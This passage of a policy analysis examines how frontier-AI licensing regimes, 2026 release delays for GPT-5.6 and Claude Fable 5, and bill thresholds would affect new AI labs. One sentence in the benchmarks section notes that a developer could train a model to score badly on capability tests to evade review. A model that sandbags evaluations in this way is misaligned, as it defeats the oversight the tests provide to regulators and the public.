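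If officials come to expect similar help from the next developer, providing it will become part of getting approved. Anthropic can spare a team and some of its chips, but a lab with a hundred researchers and too few chips would find that much harder.

The case also added a compliance task. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls that account for users' nationality. An entrant could buy them, but every extra check at sign-up gives potential customers another reason to stay with a product they already use.

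### GPT-5.6 waits for two weeks

OpenAI's delay began before GPT-5.6 launched. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said that two White House offices had asked the company to give the model only to a small set of approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its release. On June 24, Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

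The limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI gave the government the participants' names but publicly objected to the arrangement, saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. The government cleared a broad launch on July 7, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

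The White House denied approving anything, and an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies. A week earlier, in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick had written that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. A company deciding whether to launch without asking would probably pay more attention to Lutnick's, and would remember that Fable had gone offline two weeks before OpenAI agreed to wait.

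The person who spoke to Axios about the request gave the closest thing to a public criterion, saying that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, as it does with models of that caliber. By that standard, a lab could release its models freely while it was well behind the frontier, but not once it had caught up with Mythos.

### What a short delay costs

Using the entry model's assumption that a frontier model loses half its value every six months, it is possible to put a rough price on these delays:

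| Delay | Days | Share of the model's value lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, from limited preview to public release | 13 | 5% |
| Access period that some in the industry wanted | 14 | 5% |
| Fable 5, time offline | 19 | 7% |
| Longest access period under the June order | 30 | 11% |
| Longest access period in the May draft | 90 | 29% |

If a model has an expected prize of $700 million, a loss of 5% to 7% comes to $35 million to $49 million. That is about twice the $20 million assumed for the license itself, though both delays were shorter than three weeks. The change from 90 days to 30 would save the same firm almost $130 million.

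These losses are probably slightly overstated for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had some users during its preview, and both companies had a leading model under restriction from June 26 to June 30, so neither could pull far ahead in that time. GPT-5.6 reached the public days after Fable returned (Axios, *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026). Chinese developers of open-weight models, however, did not have to wait.

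The calendar also omits the companies' work with the government before the official delay. By the end of June, Anthropic had spent ten weeks working with several departments and national security agencies as they developed the order, after nearly two years of cooperation on testing. OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Fable went offline. An entrant would have to begin such conversations well before its model was ready or expect a longer wait afterward.

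Anthropic's revenue kept growing in the third quarter, so the interruption did no obvious lasting damage. A new lab with no older models to sell would have to cover the wait from its cash. If it spends $1 billion a year, a 30-day wait would use up about $82 million. Some of that would pay for useful research on its next model, but the computing capacity it had reserved for customers would sit idle.

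A wait of unknown length is harder to survive than one with a deadline, even if the two are equally long on average. If approval always takes 30 days, the model loses 11% of its value each time. If instead four applications in five are approved immediately and the fifth takes 150 days, the average wait is still 30 days and the average loss is slightly lower, at about 9%. But a firm with only three months of cash would run out of money in one case in five. An incumbent that releases several models a year can absorb one long delay among many quick approvals, while an entrant may have only one model to submit.

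Investors face the same problem. Bove thought that the risk of the government turning off Anthropic's models at will could hinder the company's plans to go public. Anthropic was nevertheless preparing to do so by late 2026, so the risk did not deter its investors, but a lab without revenue would have less to reassure them with.

### A framework that outsiders could not read

In mid-June, before the GPT-5.6 request, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions that created major uncertainty. The framework might have ended this, but three days before the deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed open questions: how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the program was truly voluntary.

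In August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the administration had finished the framework on time. Only the select companies that had seen a preview could learn much from it. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in early September to enforce its request for the framework and for the legal authority behind it. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed who had access to the framework as unknown to the public.

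In their letter asking for the framework's release, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and their co-signers argued that sharing it only with the largest AI companies could influence the structure of the market and entrench those companies' models. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but wanted the government to publish its standards, requirements and procedures.

This is a reasonable prediction, but the letter names no smaller lab that had to delay or abandon a model. Most of the labs that missed the preview may have had nothing to submit. The secrecy would hurt a firm mainly once its next model might be covered.

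Secret criteria also make favoritism easier. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank strongly critical of President Trump, warns of a hypothetical case in which a president holds back one company's model while letting a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in, release its own. The Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A firm that has quarreled with one part of the government might reasonably worry about needing approval from another.

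Incumbents also disliked the uncertainty. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that executives at frontier companies told Politico the administration's improvised oversight was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

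An official license with published tests and a deadline could therefore burden an entrant less than the informal system of 2026 burdened those first subject to it. Some of the trouble that summer came from the lack of a proper process, which makes it weaker evidence against licensing. A law would not necessarily create such a process, since Congress could require a license and let the agency keep the criteria secret.

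### Whether an entrant would fare better or worse

People can read these events in opposite ways. One reading is that the burden fell on incumbents, which is already part of the case that a license adds little. The models known to have been delayed came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI had to wait almost two weeks even though it was the more accommodating of the two.

The delays could also mean that firms without access in Washington would have waited longer, since both ended after close work with officials. OpenAI's chief executive could speak directly to the Commerce Secretary, and its experts could stay in the capital until officials had no more questions. Anthropic could offer the government staff and computing resources. A new lab can send two engineers to Washington, but it may not know which of half a dozen agencies makes the final decision.

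The first reading better describes the summer of 2026, but it has little bearing on an entrant that needs approval for its first frontier model, because neither company was in that position. The second reading is about such an entrant, but it is inferred from how the incumbents got out of trouble. Nobody knows how long Anthropic would have waited without its contacts. Officials might even have acted faster with a smaller company, since a model with few users does less damage if something goes wrong.

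How an entrant is treated also depends on how many models the government has to review. In June and July, senior officials gave two companies a great deal of attention. They could hardly do that for every large model if the number of such models grows as Kumar and Manning forecast. The government might then adopt a routine process that treats companies more equally, or officials might save their time for the companies they already know.

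### Two newer labs

In May 2026, xAI, Google and Microsoft agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had made such agreements in 2024 and since updated them (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). xAI was only three years old, which is a little evidence that a new company can get the same kind of standing arrangement as the incumbents. But its founder is one of the best-known people in Washington, so its experience may not be typical, and an agreement on testing doesn't show how quickly the government would clear a model.

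Reflection AI, the open-weight lab that raised $2 billion in 2025, is a better example because it has no famous founder. By May 2026 it was supplying the open model for the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI to speed up science, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the lab had deals with several federal agencies and billion-dollar computing agreements when it unveiled Beam in October.

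Olson (2026) reports in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race* that in the weeks before the launch, Reflection held talks in Washington and elsewhere to explain its plans. Olson doesn't mention a government review of the model, and expected it to lag behind the most advanced American models at first. The model may well have been below the classified threshold. The launch therefore shows that a two-year-old lab can explain its plans in Washington, but not how officials would treat it if they thought its model was dangerous.

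Reflection also had unusual advantages. Nvidia backs it, and it develops American open-weight models, which the government wants because American banks and the Pentagon are reluctant to use Chinese ones. A new lab offering another closed chatbot might get less attention.

Reflection would be worse off than Anthropic in one respect. Fable returned after Anthropic put a better classifier between the model and its users. A developer that publishes its weights can't do this, because people run the model on their own computers and can remove any filter that comes with it. It also can't withdraw the model if someone finds a problem three days after release, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. Officials would therefore have good reason to be stricter with such a model before its release. If a license required safeguards like Fable's, an open-weight entrant couldn't get one by spending more money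 or waiting longer. It would have to keep its weights private or stay below the threshold.

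## Designs meant to spare new entrants

Nearly every proposal for overseeing frontier AI comes with a promise to spare startups. Legislators, companies and campaign groups have suggested several ways to do this, and a license could use any of them. Following one firm through these rules shows how long it would stay exempt under each.

Suppose a two-year-old lab has raised $2 billion. It spent $250 million on AI research and development in its first year and $700 million in its second, when it had $20 million in revenue. It has just trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $70 million on rented H100s. In its third year it raises more money, spends $1.2 billion, trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and has $100 million in revenue.

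### A threshold that follows the largest run

Kumar and Manning also tested a frontier-connected threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. In their median forecast, 14 to 16 new models a year exceed it from 2025 to 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. Under a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the forecast number of new models a year doubles between 2026 and 2028.

The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest stays level because of how the simulation divides up training compute. About 90% of each year's total goes to these models. If they use 40% as much compute as the largest on average, and the largest uses 15% of the total, there are 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.15) = 15 of them. The calculation doesn't include the total amount of compute, so cheaper chips and bigger budgets don't change the result.

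More competition would increase the number of models covered. If many firms trained at the top and the largest run took only 5% of the total, the same formula would give 45 models. A frontier-connected threshold therefore stops covering firms that fall behind, but it still covers every new firm that catches up. By similar arithmetic, a threshold set at half the largest run would cover only about five models a year instead of 15.

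The lab can't tell whether it needs a license without knowing the size of the largest run. If that was Grok 4's, at roughly 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3.5 × 10^25, and the lab needs a license. If another company has secretly used 10^27 FLOP, the threshold is 10^26 and the lab doesn't need one. The law would have to specify whether foreign runs count and require developers to report their runs. Otherwise, an incumbent could keep the threshold low for its rivals by not disclosing its largest run. A single huge and wasteful run, on the other hand, would raise the threshold enough to exempt nearly everyone else.

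This design also exempts models that were recently at the frontier. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, a run the size of today's largest would need no license after about 20 months, however dangerous the model.

### Revenue

California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue thresholds. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), a developer above the compute threshold has to publish a full safety framework only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A developer with less revenue has to publish only a high-level transparency report. In an earlier analysis, apparently of the same bill, the committee put the revenue threshold at $100 million to protect smaller startups.

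The draft Great American AI Act, which two House members released in June 2026, also uses a $500 million revenue threshold to define large frontier developers, Cybersecurity Dive reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft also sets a revenue threshold for ordinary "frontier developers."

A revenue trigger spares firms that have no older models to sell while they wait for approval. Appenzeller and Perault favor revenue triggers because a company with enough revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors.

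They think the $5 million threshold in a Colorado proposal would cover many startups. They prefer the thresholds in a Texas proposal, set at $100 billion in revenue, and a federal antitrust bill, set at $550 billion. Those would certainly spare entrants, but Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, so a $100 billion threshold would almost certainly have exempted it that year, while covering Google and Microsoft. A frontier license that exempts a leading developer is hard to justify on safety grounds.

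Even at $500 million, a revenue trigger misses dangerous models from firms that earn little. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could have used its $3 billion in funding to train a very large model without coming near the threshold. A developer that gives away its model's weights may also have many users but little revenue. And a company could keep its revenue low by having a sister company sell the model, unless the law counts both companies' revenue.

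### Spending on research and development

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to count what a developer spends, partly because training compute is hard to define. They ask whether it should include the computing used to produce synthetic data, or a failed run that restarts from an earlier checkpoint. They also ask whether the rule should cover a model trained below the threshold if it uses a more efficient design that the developer's larger, regulated model discovered. Each question has several reasonable answers, and developers will prefer the ones that keep them under the threshold.

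Measuring a firm's total spending avoids most of these questions, although companies can move spending around too, for example by having a partner buy the chips or provide computing in return for shares.

Of the money tests, a spending test helps heavily funded entrants least. They spend billions before they earn much, so the rule covers them when a delay would hurt most. Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold also counts planned spending, so it would cover the lab at the start of its third year, before the lab had trained its larger model. A firm with MiniMax's budget would stay exempt.

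*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), sets a much lower spending threshold. It covers developers that have started a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test adds little protection for new entrants today, because one run of that size costs about $140 million on rented chips. It would matter more if computing became much cheaper. The blueprint proposes binding safety standards and government inspections, but not a license.

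### Tiers

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses compute, revenue and spending together to sort developers into three tiers. Each tier keeps the duties of the one below:

| Tier | Test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending within 36 months | Safety framework, registration and a yearly outside audit |
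| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending within 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The bill counts a company's spending regardless of how the company accounts for it, and includes the revenue and spending of the company's affiliates. Including affiliates makes it harder for a company to avoid a tier by splitting itself up. It could also put a startup in a higher tier from the start if its owner controls large companies, as Musk does.

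If Congress required a license for the top tier, it would cover OpenAI and Anthropic but hardly any new entrants, because the tier includes only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. A company must meet both the spending and revenue tests, so a new lab could spend $15 billion and still be exempt until its revenue passed that threshold.

A lab in a lower tier could build a model just as risky as an incumbent's. To address this danger, the bill would give the Commerce Secretary an emergency power to suspend any frontier developer's model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would need a fresh finding to renew it. The Secretary would also have to justify the order at a hearing. ARI's version limits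 the government more, since an order would lapse after 72 hours unless officials asked a court to extend it.

An entrant would much rather face a suspension power than a license. But a 90-day suspension costs a lab about as much as a 90-day wait for approval, and the lab may also lose customers it has just won. The power is of little use once a model's weights are public.

### Benchmarks and Hassabis's exemption

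The standards body that Hassabis proposed would test models directly. A model would be "Frontier-class" if it passed thresholds on the body's benchmarks, and labs would share such models for review up to 30 days before release. Non-frontier models, "say from startups or academia", would be exempt.

A startup keeps this exemption only as long as its models are not very good. Losing it means becoming a Frontier Lab, which Hassabis says "would carry significant prestige" and be open to any organization. For a lab with a single product, it could also mean a month without sales. The lab in the example might or might not keep the exemption. Anthropic advanced the frontier in 2026 with some models that took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a lab with equally good methods might do so with 5 × 10^25, but it would find out only after paying for the training run.

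Unlike compute thresholds, benchmarks can catch a dangerous model that was trained with little compute. They also don't favor an incumbent for training efficiently. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the chosen tests, or limit how long it can reason during testing. Hassabis expects the body to replace outdated tests, perhaps quarterly at first, and eventually to write private ones. Private tests stop developers from practicing for a high score but do less to stop them from aiming for a low one.

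### The same lab under each trigger

Other federal bills have used compute to help set their scope. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* used 10^26 operations in its definition of a covered model. A bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal would require testing before release for any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

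Most of the rules below do not require a license. The table shows whether the lab would need one if Congress required a license at the same trigger. The frontier-connected threshold is based on an assumed largest run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP today and four times that a year later.

| Trigger | Lab today | Lab a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | Covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP alone | Not covered | Covered |
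| A tenth of the largest run | Covered | Covered |
| Half of the largest run | Not covered | Not covered |
| 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue (SB 53's full duties) | Not covered | Not covered |
| $1 billion a year in R&D spending (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^25 FLOP, with $500 million in revenue or $1 billion in R&D spending (Anthropic) | Not covered | Covered |
| 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training spending (ARI) | Not covered | Covered |
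| FRONTIER Act, large tier | Not covered | Covered |
| FRONTIER Act, very large tier | Not covered | Not covered |
| Benchmarks (Hassabis) | Depends on its score | Depends on its score |

Most of the triggers spare the lab today, but fewer than half of those still spare it a year later. The ones that do are the two that require a lot of revenue and the one whose threshold stays closest to the largest training run. A firm with $20 million in total funding would be exempt under nearly all of these rules in both years, so supporters can truthfully say that the rules protect startups.

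### Deadlines

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require "the most capable frontier models" to be evaluated by CAISI, the government's AI testing body, before their public release. It sets no numerical threshold for these models, so a new lab could not tell from the blueprint whether it was covered. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

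A license could have the same kind of deadline, with automatic approval if the regulator did nothing by then. The license would then work like a power to block releases. The deadline would greatly help a lab with a few months of cash.

In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that such a rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since models are most likely to be released unchecked when evaluators are busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. With a 30-day deadline and one 30-day extension, a model that loses half its value every six months would lose at most 21% while waiting, which is a real loss but one a lab can plan for.

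Developers and regulators could also get around a deadline. Developers could submit several models at once to overload the evaluators, and a regulator could pause the deadline by asking for more documents or reject an application just before it expired. Even if neither side did this, automatic approval might not open the whole market. OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that lack a recognized safety evaluation, so a lab whose evaluation never finished could sell to the public but not to the government. That would be a serious loss for a company like Reflection AI, which works with several agencies.

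OpenAI wants a law that reduces risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan replies that OpenAI's blueprint claims to protect new entrants without specifying how, and that its audits and evaluations would still act as a "tollbooth" for a startup entering the frontier tier. How much the audits and evaluations would harm startups depends on where the threshold is and who pays for them, and OpenAI leaves both open.

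### Subsidies and fees

Unlike exemptions, subsidies help new entrants without letting risky models through. The government can pay part of an entrant's compliance costs, waive its fees or test its model for free, and still apply the same standard to everyone.

They help much less with delay. In the entry model, a $20 million license with a three-month wait raised the expected prize a firm needs to enter from $500 million to $735 million. If the government paid the $20 million, the firm would still need $707 million. If the firm paid the $20 million itself but waited only one month, it would need about $584 million. Spending on more evaluators would therefore probably help frontier entrants more than grants would.

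By contrast, a full subsidy would lower the required prize for a firm that wants to train a $10 million model from $42 million to $14 million. But a license limited to the frontier wouldn't cover such a firm, so subsidies would be most useful if the license already covered models it was never meant for.

The way an industry-funded body sets its dues also affects new entrants. Suppose Hassabis's body costs $200 million a year and has six members. If they split the bill equally, each pays about $33 million, which is more than the lab's revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue is $100 billion, the lab pays $40,000. Revenue-based dues are better for the lab's finances, but the body would then get almost all its money from the incumbents.

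### Start dates and expiry dates

A license's start date can favor incumbents. Hashim and colleagues report that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If a license had the same grace period, incumbents could release several more models without approval, while a lab founded during that period might need approval for its first model.

An expiry date is supposed to help later entrants, because Congress has to vote again to keep the law. Under ARI's blueprint, the law would expire after nine years, which is a very long time in this industry. If the cost of a given capability fell fourfold a year, a $500 million training run would cost about $2,000 after nine years. The capital barrier to matching today's models would disappear long before Congress had to reconsider the law. An expiry date after two or three years would suit the pace of AI better, though investors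 would then have to guess what would replace the law.

A short expiry also gives incumbents a regular chance to lobby. Some might ask Congress to drop the license, but those that have already paid for compliance teams might want to keep it, especially if their rivals have not.

### Who would move the lines

People will blame a regulator if a model it exempted helps someone commit a terrible attack, but few will notice if a threshold left too low keeps a startup from forming. Officials therefore have more reason to lower a threshold or leave it alone than to raise it.

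The July FRONTIER Act guards against part of this by letting the responsible Commerce official raise its thresholds but never lower them. The official must review them at least every two years and publish the decision. An entrant could then be fairly sure that a model below the threshold would stay exempt unless Congress changed the law. But the regulator could not respond if better methods made smaller models dangerous. Even the emergency orders cover only frontier models, so they would not apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

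The official could still decide not to raise a threshold, and more models would then cross it each year. ARI would have its regulator adjust the compute threshold up or down on a fixed schedule and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. SB 53's thresholds depend on the California legislature, which has many other things to do. Hassabis's benchmarks would depend on a body that the leading labs would mostly fund.

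The standards can also rise. Under ARI's blueprint, they could never be loosened, and if a developer showed that a stronger safety measure was possible, the government could respond by requiring more from everyone in the next round. This rewards good safety work, but it also gives a rich incumbent a way to raise its rivals' costs. A lab that entered in 2031 might have to meet a much higher standard on its first model than the incumbents met on theirs, even if the threshold had been kept up to date.

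A law could raise its compute threshold by a set factor every year unless the regulator published evidence that models below the new level were still dangerous. Inaction by the regulator would then favor new entrants.
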